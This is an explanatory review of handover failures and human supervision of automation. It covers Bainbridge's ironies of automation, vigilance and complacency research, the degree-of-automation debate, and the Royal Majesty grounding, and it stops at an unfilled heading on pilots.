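# Handover failures and human supervision of partly automated systems

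## Supervisory control and Bainbridge's argument about the human backup

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot flies, as do operators in a chemical plant's control room and programmers who hand a job to an AI agent (an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools). The person may have little to do for hours and then have to act within seconds on a problem the automation could not handle.

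Partly automated systems with intermediate autonomy do most of a task but rely on a person to monitor, approve or take over. Engineers call the transfer of control from the automation to the person a handover or, from the person's side, a takeover. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave a classic account of why handovers go wrong in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together. Her argument depends on which parts of the task the automation does and which it leaves to the person.

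### The supervisor's job

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gave the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions, adjusts them now and then, and receives information from a computer that closes a control loop. This means that the computer measures the process through its own sensors, acts on it, measures the result and acts again, without waiting for the person. The broad sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that expand a brief command into detailed actions without checking their effect. Because supervisors see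 and act only through the computer, they may not know whether it is checking its results.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. The supervisor makes small adjustments in quick succession while monitoring, goes back to give new instructions after intervening, and applies lessons to planning only after a long delay. A supervisor who seldom intervenes therefore has few chances to learn.

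Automation can handle the worst emergencies as well as routine events, leaving people an irregular set of tasks in between. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, electronic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities by inserting boron rods and injecting coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures on their own.

How closely supervisors watch a system depends on how much they trust it. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that perceived trustworthiness drives their behaviour, whatever the actual reliability. An operator with too little trust wastes time checking low-level functions. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators sometimes chose a computer algorithm over doing a task themselves, despite readily available evidence that they could do it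 better and faster.

### What the automation takes over

Older accounts ranked automation on a single scale, from full human control to full computer control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four stages of work that a machine can do: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. *What to Automate* (2013) uses "type" of automation for the stage that the machine supports and "level" for how person and machine divide control.

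The stages help show what remains for the person to do. Hospital software that warns of a dangerous drug combination automates some of the analysis and leaves the choice and the action to the doctor. An autopilot automates all four stages for the narrow task of holding a course and altitude. An AI agent that must ask before running a command has already gathered the information, analysed it and chosen the action, so the person only approves or rejects that action before the last stage. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the types and levels of automation carefully because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

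The terms for automated driving in cars come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards and supervises constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under defined conditions. The person need not supervise, but must take over when the car issues a request or when a vehicle fault becomes evident.

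These levels describe people's roles, which can differ from what people actually do. In a revision of the same taxonomy, SAE International (2026) described the levels in plainer words but still defined a role as what the design expects of a person. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The classification is useful for engineers and lawyers, but it does not show whether people can do what the role requires.

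### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, who worked at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals and power. She began with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove them. She pointed out that designers are human too, and that their errors can be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that figures on such errors were hard to interpret and that people who had them were reluctant to publish them. More importantly, a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves behind "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody has chosen these tasks because they suit a person or belong together, and few designers have thought about how to support the person who does them.

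The operator still has to monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring. She cited Mackworth's vigilance research, in which people watched for rare signals, and wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then someone must notice when an alarm fails, and operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to look, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

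Bainbridge also objected that even an attentive operator must judge whether the automatic controller is doing its job well, although the plant uses the controller because it does that job better than the operator. A computer that applies fully specified rules works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this task impossible, which is too strong as a general rule because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys. Her objection holds where the operator would have to repeat the computer's reasoning to judge the result.

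In a hypothetical chemical reactor, an automatic controller keeps the temperature fixed by adjusting a cooling valve. As deposits build up in the cooling pipes over several hours, the controller opens the valve further, and the displayed temperature stays constant. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way by counteracting the change, which hides the trend until the process is beyond control. Eventually the valve is fully open, the temperature rises, an alarm sounds and the operator takes over.

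The operator first has to steady the reactor by hand, perhaps by cutting the flow of raw material, and this takes skill. Bainbridge cited several studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another (a step change). Experienced operators used the fewest possible actions, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, it swung back and forth around the target. This skill depends partly on timing and partly on gain (the size of the correction for a given error), and Bainbridge thought these refinements suffered most from disuse.

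The gain of an operator's corrections affects whether an error shrinks or grows. Suppose the reactor is 10 degrees too hot, each correction takes full effect before the next one, and the operator always corrects by *k* times the error, where *k* is the gain. Each new error is then (1 − *k*) times the last. With *k* = 1, the error disappears after one correction. With *k* = 1.8, it runs 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1 and shrinks slowly; with *k* = 2.2, it runs 10, −12, 14.4 and keeps growing. Delay makes matters worse because an operator who sees no response yet may correct again. Operators who are out of practice also have trouble interpreting strange readings, which may come from a plant fault or from their own misjudged correction.

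After steadying the temperature, the operator still has to find out why it rose. Blocked pipes, a failed pump, a faulty sensor and a runaway reaction need different responses, and the operator needs long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves to choose among them. Bainbridge gave two reasons why people who monitor an automated plant will lack this knowledge. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they develop this kind only by applying it and finding out whether they were right. Classroom lessons without practical exercises are a poor substitute. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

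The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge called this picture "working storage" and said it consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and expects to use, not remembered raw readings. Someone who had been running the reactor by hand would know that the valve had been creeping open all morning and might already suspect the pipes. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel for the process. An operator who responds to the alarm without it must either act on very little information or spend time investigating while the temperature rises.

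Practice can restore manual skill and, with good feedback, build long-term knowledge. But it cannot tell operators the current state of the process, which even an expert will not know after a period of not following it. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is wrong and the usual actions will not work, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Lack of practice reduces their skill and increases their workload, and the same is true of pilots who rarely fly by hand.

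Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual control unless managers stayed to watch them. She read this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, since without it their job is very boring but carries great responsibility. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that operators' own wishes affect how a plant runs.

### Her remedies

Bainbridge did not want to abandon automation. For rare events that someone must notice quickly, she recommended alarms, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", and some automatic analysis of them, because many flashing red lights confuse people. Displays could also show target values beside the actual ones, but she doubted that this would achieve much alone, since nobody keeps watching a screen that almost never shows a fault, and a computer that can generate the correct values can also compare them with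 the actual ones.

Her more original advice was that automatic systems should "fail obviously", so that the operator could tell they had failed, whereas engineers often admire graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually. She also wanted the automation to monitor the variables for unusual movement. In the imagined reactor, an alarm on the valve's position would have revealed the blocked pipes hours before the temperature moved. Where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She rejected adding artificial failures to keep operators awake, because operators would then stop trusting the system.

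Bainbridge's advice on takeover depended on the time available between a takeover request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit, which later researchers call the time budget. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator has time to diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. Some failures leave less time than that, and some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop. In these cases, operators may gain time by using responses that have become automatic through practice on a realistic simulator, and the machine should perform any actions they do not have time for. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote,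 they should not build the process.

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that suggestion was "laughable", they needed simulators, which could be primitive for learning a plant's basic behaviour but had to be realistic for practising fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures don't cover unforeseen faults either, so managers rely on the operator to handle them. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to the whole discipline, whose usual solutions treat variability in human performance as a liability, although few would work without it.

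All this costs money, and the cost may not fall as the automation improves. Bainbridge called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

In the last part of her paper, Bainbridge considered how a computer might instead support a person who stays in control, by giving advice, catching errors, improving displays or taking over some tasks under heavy load. She warned that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the sequence themselves, and get no practice in thinking. People must also know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will be confused, like members of a human team that hasn't settled who does what.

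### Which claims can be tested

Part of Bainbridge's argument needs no experiment. If designers automate everything they can, what remains is by definition what they could not automate. Other claims are predictions about behaviour, and researchers can check them:

- People detect fewer rare signals as a period of monitoring goes on.
- They check a system less after it has worked well for a long time.
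- Manual skill and knowledge of the process fade with disuse.
- People who have been watching a process handle a failure worse than people who have been controlling it.

An experimenter can give watchers and active controllers the same failure and compare how many notice it, how long they take to respond and how well they recover. Researchers usually measure response speed by takeover time, the interval from a takeover request or critical event to the person's first deliberate control input. Takeover time does not measure whether that input was correct, so a fair test of Bainbridge's claim must also measure the quality of the recovery.

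The studies available to Bainbridge in 1983 had mixed results. In one that Ephrath reported in 1980, computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people did better by hand when they managed a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft and more deeply in emergencies aboard it, possibly because the autopilot freed them to think. So automation can help a person who is overloaded, and Bainbridge's argument is strongest where the person has little else to do.

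Later work has mostly kept Bainbridge's concern but softened the wording. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), an experimental study, concluded that turning active controllers into passive monitors "can be a problematic design choice", especially when society still holds the monitor responsible for the outcome. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields and found that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Such case studies can show that a problem still occurs but not how often, which a designer needs to know when choosing between two imperfect arrangements.

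### Four kinds of failure

"The human failed to intervene" can describe different events, and a remedy for one may not help with another. When a person misses a problem, they fail to notice the available evidence because they are looking elsewhere or have stopped looking closely. Better alarms are the natural remedy. When a person misreads the automation's state, they may be attentive but wrong about what it is doing. For example, an operator may think a controller is following a sensor when it has switched to an estimate. More vigilance helps little if the display looks the same in either case, so the system has to show its state clearly.

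In a poor takeover, the person knows that they must act but responds too late, or responds promptly but wrongly, because they lack skill, knowledge, time or a current understanding of the situation. An alarm that leaves only two seconds to respond can turn a missed problem into a poor takeover without preventing the accident.

Of these failures, Bainbridge's paper covers reflexive approval least, because her operators mostly watched a process rather than answering questions about it. In reflexive approval, the system pauses for approval and the person grants it without weighing the request. The person notices the request and may respond very quickly. The closest case in her paper is the operator who fills in the log without taking in the numbers. Requiring an action proves only that the person performed it, and adding warnings and confirmation steps to prevent missed problems also gives people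 more practice at dismissing such prompts.

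## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable automation

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention came from experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948. The Royal Air Force had asked him to study how well people stayed attentive over a long watch. Mackworth built a stand-in for a radar screen, which became known as the clock test. A pointer moved around a clock-like dial in single steps and occasionally made a double step, which the watcher had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Noyes, in a short history of this research, adds that people took longer to detect the double steps.

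Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it and reproduces results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

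Mackworth also looked for remedies. Shorter watches, rest breaks and telling people how well they were doing all helped, and a mid-session telephone call could reduce or remove the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive, as an employer does when telling a supervisor to stay alert, was the only one of these measures that had no effect.

### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

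Watchers may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from the background, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets introduced to psychology in 1954, separates these causes by using false alarms as well as correct detections.

The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies from one event to the next and follows a bell curve. Real signals give more evidence on average, so their curve lies further along the scale, but the two curves overlap. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the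 share of signals that the watcher reports and *F* is the share of non-signals that the watcher wrongly reports, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.023) is about −2. A higher *c* means the watcher is more reluctant to report.

Suppose a watcher reports 84% of signals at the start of a shift and 69% an hour later. The false alarms show what has changed:

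| | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| An hour later, if the watcher is more reluctant | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| An hour later, if the watcher discriminates less well | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A clearer display would help someone who has become worse at telling signals from non-signals, while someone who has become reluctant to report doubtful cases may need only a reason to report them, such as a reminder of the consequences of missing a signal.

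Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the decrement reflects a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By 1977 Swets had concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained part of the decrement and often explained all of it. In 1979 Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline. Klein and Feltmate review the six decades of debate since 1963.

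Some of those declines may be measurement artefacts. Vigilance experiments usually produce very few false alarms. In the example above, a watcher who sees 200 non-signals would give about five false alarms at first and one after becoming more reluctant, a drop too small to measure reliably. If there are no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion lowers only the hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 by asking people to spot words for four-legged creatures. They mixed in words for other creatures, which drew more false alarms than words for ordinary objects. When they compared the targets with these lures alone, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

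A watcher can also miss signals by looking away or thinking about something else, and these lapses reduce both hits and false alarms. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lapses, a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion together. Other researchers applied the same method to a large existing data set and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that much of the measured loss may be spurious, but they think it goes too far to dismiss it in every task. The evidence is firmer for a stricter criterion, which implies that people half notice some of the signals they miss but don't report them.

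### When signals are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Baddeley and Colquhoun tested this in 1969 by showing people a row of six discs every two seconds and asking whether one was slightly larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disc varied between people, from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people found a smaller share of them and gave fewer false alarms, which is consistent with a stricter criterion, meaning that they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target. The criterion also became stricter as the session went on, more so when targets were rare.

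A person can behave this way without being careless. If a fraction *p* of events are signals, the criterion that produces the fewest errors overall is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

For someone with a *d′* of 2, this gives a criterion of 0.29 when 36% of events are signals, and the person misses 24% of the signals. When 2% of events are signals, the best criterion is 1.95 and the person misses 83% of them. That person is wrong on 1.8% of all events, compared with 2% for someone who never reports a signal.

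Minimising the number of errors is the wrong aim if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 49 times as much harm, the best criterion for the 2% case drops to zero, and the person catches 84% of the signals. But in 1,000 events, the person makes about 17 correct detections and raises 155 false alarms. Supervisors who stop a process for each of those alarms will soon face pressure to stop it less often, and then they will miss more signals.

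People also have to learn how rare the signals are. Craig proposed in 1978 that they start a session expecting too many and gradually cut their reports to match the true rate, and the results of 30 published studies fitted this idea well. On this view, the vigilance decrement occurs partly because people correctly learn how seldom signals appear. They learn the same thing from reliable automation, because the more faults it handles, the fewer it leaves for them to find.

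### Too much work or too little

Craig's proposal explains why people become reluctant to report, but not why their attention lapses. On the resource-depletion account, monitoring is demanding mental work that uses up a limited capacity faster than the person can restore it. On the underload account, monitoring gives people too little to do, so their alertness drops and their thoughts wander.

Some evidence favours depletion. In the conditions that See and colleagues pooled, sensitivity fell more steeply at faster event rates in certain kinds of task, including those in which people compared a sound or light with a remembered one. Faster events mean more work per minute, so they should exhaust capacity sooner. Other results are harder to explain by depletion. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call restored performance even though it added work. In a 1958 study by Jenkins, interruptions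 every five minutes markedly reduced the decrement, although they lasted 30 seconds, which seems a short time for an exhausted capacity to recover.

The effects of rest breaks and stimulants fit either account. Posner suggested in 1975 that different processes operate depending on how fast events arrive. The brain may respond less and less to each event in a rapid stream of similar ones, while a slow stream may lower general alertness. Klein and Feltmate also doubt that any single theory will explain all the findings. Underload seems the more likely problem for someone watching automation that rarely needs help, unless the job also involves scanning many fast-changing displays.

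The two accounts lead to opposite advice about workload. If monitoring exhausts people, they need less to do, but if it bores them, an extra task might keep them alert. Employers have another reason to add tasks, since automation frees some of the supervisor's time. Experiments with more than one task show how the extra work can affect monitoring.

### Complacency with several tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. An earlier account of the work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail the version with several tasks, which 24 people performed. These participants used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks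 to keep two of them at a set level, while software monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten minutes. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. This was a silent failure, an automation failure that gives the person no warning. The experimenters told participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also to focus on the other two tasks.

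For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some of them and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant and variable reliability did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, those with variable reliability did significantly better in every ten-minute block. After 40 minutes, they were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while detection stayed low among those with constant reliability. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off without restoring any warning. The participants used to constant reliability improved but still did worse than the others.

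Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted this as complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. They had predicted the difference from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early on and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Participants had less chance to form such a view when the software's performance kept changing.

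Fatigue cannot easily explain the result. Everyone worked for the same time on the same tasks, so fatigue should have affected both groups. The people with constant reliability also improved after the software stopped working, late in the final session, whereas tired people would probably have kept getting worse. The strongest evidence comes from the 1993 study, in which Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the gauges as their only task. These people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work that competed for attention, whereas the vigilance decrement can appear when a person has nothing to do but watch.

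Showing that people checked too little is harder. Looking away from reliable software to do other work can be sensible, and the instructions encouraged it. But participants whose software had constant reliability did no better at tracking or fuel management than the others, so neglecting the gauges brought them no measurable benefit. They also neglected the gauges about as much when the software missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes as when it missed two, which is hard to defend as a reasonable response to reliability. This similarity also means that the prevalence effect does not explain the result, although the effect might appear if failures were much rarer than either rate.

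A more recent experiment, reported in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability had to decline, without warning, before people judged that the aid was failing. People whose aid started out 90% reliable needed a larger decline than people in the comparison condition, and this difference remained after 80 and 100 trials. In both conditions, people noticed smaller declines the longer they monitored. Longer monitoring gives people more evidence of a gradual change, but also more opportunity for their attention to lapse.

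### Degrees of automation and the lumberjack effect

These experiments varied how often the automation worked. Designers also choose how much of the job it does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a scheme that divides automation into four stages. In this scheme, a system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and others predicted that a higher degree would improve performance while the automation worked and worsen it when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

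*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and others tested the prediction. They collected 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, counting conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from +1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order.

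The average tau for routine performance was +0.51 across 16 experiments, so more automation usually went with better results. In nine experiments the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. The average for these was −0.34, so people tended to do worse if they had previously had more help. Reported workload tended to fall as automation increased (−0.24), and so did situation awareness (−0.29), a person's grasp of what is happening in the system. The last two trends were weak, and individual experiments often contradicted them.

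The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, and they advised designers concerned about breakdowns to leave people some part in those choices. This is plausible and agrees with Bainbridge's view of how operators keep a mental picture of the plant. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule.

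Tau also measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large it is. A designer cannot tell from a value of −0.34 whether people will take one second longer to recover or one minute. The designer needs to know that, and how often the automation will fail, to decide whether the benefit in routine operation is worth the risk. Most of the participants were students, and only three experiments used experts.

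### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the effect would carry over to professionals doing complex work. Skraaning's institute in Norway had run experiments in simulated control rooms since the 1990s. The two researchers subtitled their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from a general model. They wanted researchers to study particular settings closely and draw design principles from them.

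*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) uses results from expert operators in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a nuclear plant's entire control room. Eight crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with software that did different amounts of the work, in an order that varied between crews. In every scenario a valve stuck open. The crews handled this fault no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness seemed to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

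Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their model, because the valve had failed while the software that guided the crews through the procedures kept working. Nobody would expect software designed to help with plant faults to make people worse at handling them while it was working properly. A proper test would have made the software stop or recommend a wrong step. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between that and performance after a failure.

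Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness, in which operators rated how important various plant readings were. They pointed out that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews gave these ratings after each scenario, by which time they may have worked out what had happened. When asked about the software, however, the crews reported more trouble staying involved in the task as automation increased, which is what the lumberjack model predicts.

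Eight crews may also have been too few. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least roughly 1.2 times the standard deviation, across crews, of the difference between conditions. A smaller effect could matter in a nuclear plant and still be missed. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained that null results are informative and suspected that the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory. Their data cannot settle this, because finding no significant difference does not show that the difference is close to zero.

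The critics make the stronger case about this experiment, but they have not shown that the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that this question remains open. They mention that aviation accident reports often cite lost situation awareness. But such reports, like the case studies of Bainbridge's ironies, cannot show how often the problem occurs.

### Which tasks and failures carry the cost

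The dispute over the stuck valve is part of a wider question about what counts as an automation failure, which Jamieson and Skraaning later argued researchers define too narrowly. Software can work exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing because a faulty sensor gives it false readings. The operator then has to work out that the readings are wrong as well as take over the task. Many experiments simulate a simpler failure, a sudden loss of function with no cause that participants could discover, so their results may not apply to a fault of this kind.

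Returning to manual control does not always harm performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do the flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, automated one task for the next ten, and then returned it to them. They repeated this cycle four times. While one task was automated, people generally did better at the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the automated task back. The handovers came on a regular schedule, after only ten minutes of automation, and people had no fault to diagnose.

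Having other tasks to do also seems to matter, since complacency disappeared in the 1993 study when people had only the gauges to watch. The nuclear crews were working through a checklist with no separate task, which may be another reason more automation did them no harm. But the meta-analysis found no clear difference between experiments with one task and those with several, though it included too few experiments to rule out a difference.

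Nearly all these studies expose people to far more failures than they would meet at work. In the complacency experiment, participants had to handle two or seven malfunctions that the automation missed every ten minutes. People often miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones, so averaging over many failures can hide the poor response to the first. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still limit performance if automation were between 99% and 100% reliable. At that level, a supervisor might work for months before the first failure, without the practice that the experiment's participants got within minutes.

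## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and mode confusion

The satellite navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had worked well for about three years when it lost its signal in June 1995. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. It ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the accident to a loose antenna cable and a change in the navigation system that no officer noticed.

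### The change to dead reckoning

The ship left its pier at 12:03 on 9 June. At about 12:30, the navigator compared the positions given by the GPS receiver and by Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land, and found that they agreed to within about a mile. At 12:52, the GPS receiver lost its signal. The signal returned at 13:09 but was permanently lost by 13:12. The antenna cable had come away from its connector. It ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked, but the investigators could not establish what had pulled it loose.

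Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship west-southwest. A sideways drift of half a knot produces an error of 17 miles in 33 hours.

The receiver gave several signs of the change. It chirped like a wristwatch for one second, showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, marked its position data as invalid and closed a switch that could set off an external alarm. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. The autopilot's software did not check for the invalid mark. The autopilot's makers had assumed that a GPS receiver would send only satellite positions, and blanks or nothing new if it failed.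 The receiver's makers had assumed that other equipment would read the mark.

As a check, the autopilot kept a separate dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they drifted away from the true position together and the alarm did not sound.

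The NTSB said that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours. That fits the time since departure, but the ship grounded at 22:25 on 10 June, about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

### The checks that could have revealed it

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. Because they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, the chart was bound to agree with the electronic map and could not serve as a check on the automation. They had to read those coordinates from the screen that displayed "SOL" and "DR". All the watch officers knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them.

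Their earlier experience may explain this. The receiver had often lost its signal for a few minutes, and it had shown the letters and chirped each time. The position on the map had also jumped, which usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm. The officers had learned to rely on that alarm, and the NTSB suggested they may have learned to ignore the letters. This time the position did not jump, so it did not set off the alarm.

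Loran-C was working and showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The second officer regarded it as a backup and did not compare it with GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, because by 19:20 the ship was probably passing a buoy about 15 miles from the one he expected. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

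The depth sounder could also have warned them. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but someone had left it at 0 metres, the setting for use in port. At the usual setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The last few hours offered several other clues:

| Time on 10 June | Clue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | A radar target passed where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. | Sun glare stopped him from identifying it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. |
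| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. |
| About 21:45 and 22:00 | The next buoy had not appeared. | The second officer twice told the captain that he had seen it. |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead. | The second officer did nothing, and the ship sailed through it. |
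| 22:20 | The ship swerved unexpectedly. | The second officer began steering by hand, and the captain ran to the bridge. |

The second officer explained his false report by saying he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. He had his radar set to a range of 6 miles. When the captain set another radar to 12 miles, he saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, but the ship ran aground before it could turn.

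The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's inaction, the company's training and the design of the system. Complacency fits much of this behaviour, but the officers did plot positions, look for buoys and answer the captain's questions. They interpreted what they found on the assumption that the ship was still navigating by satellite.

### What pilots know about their automation

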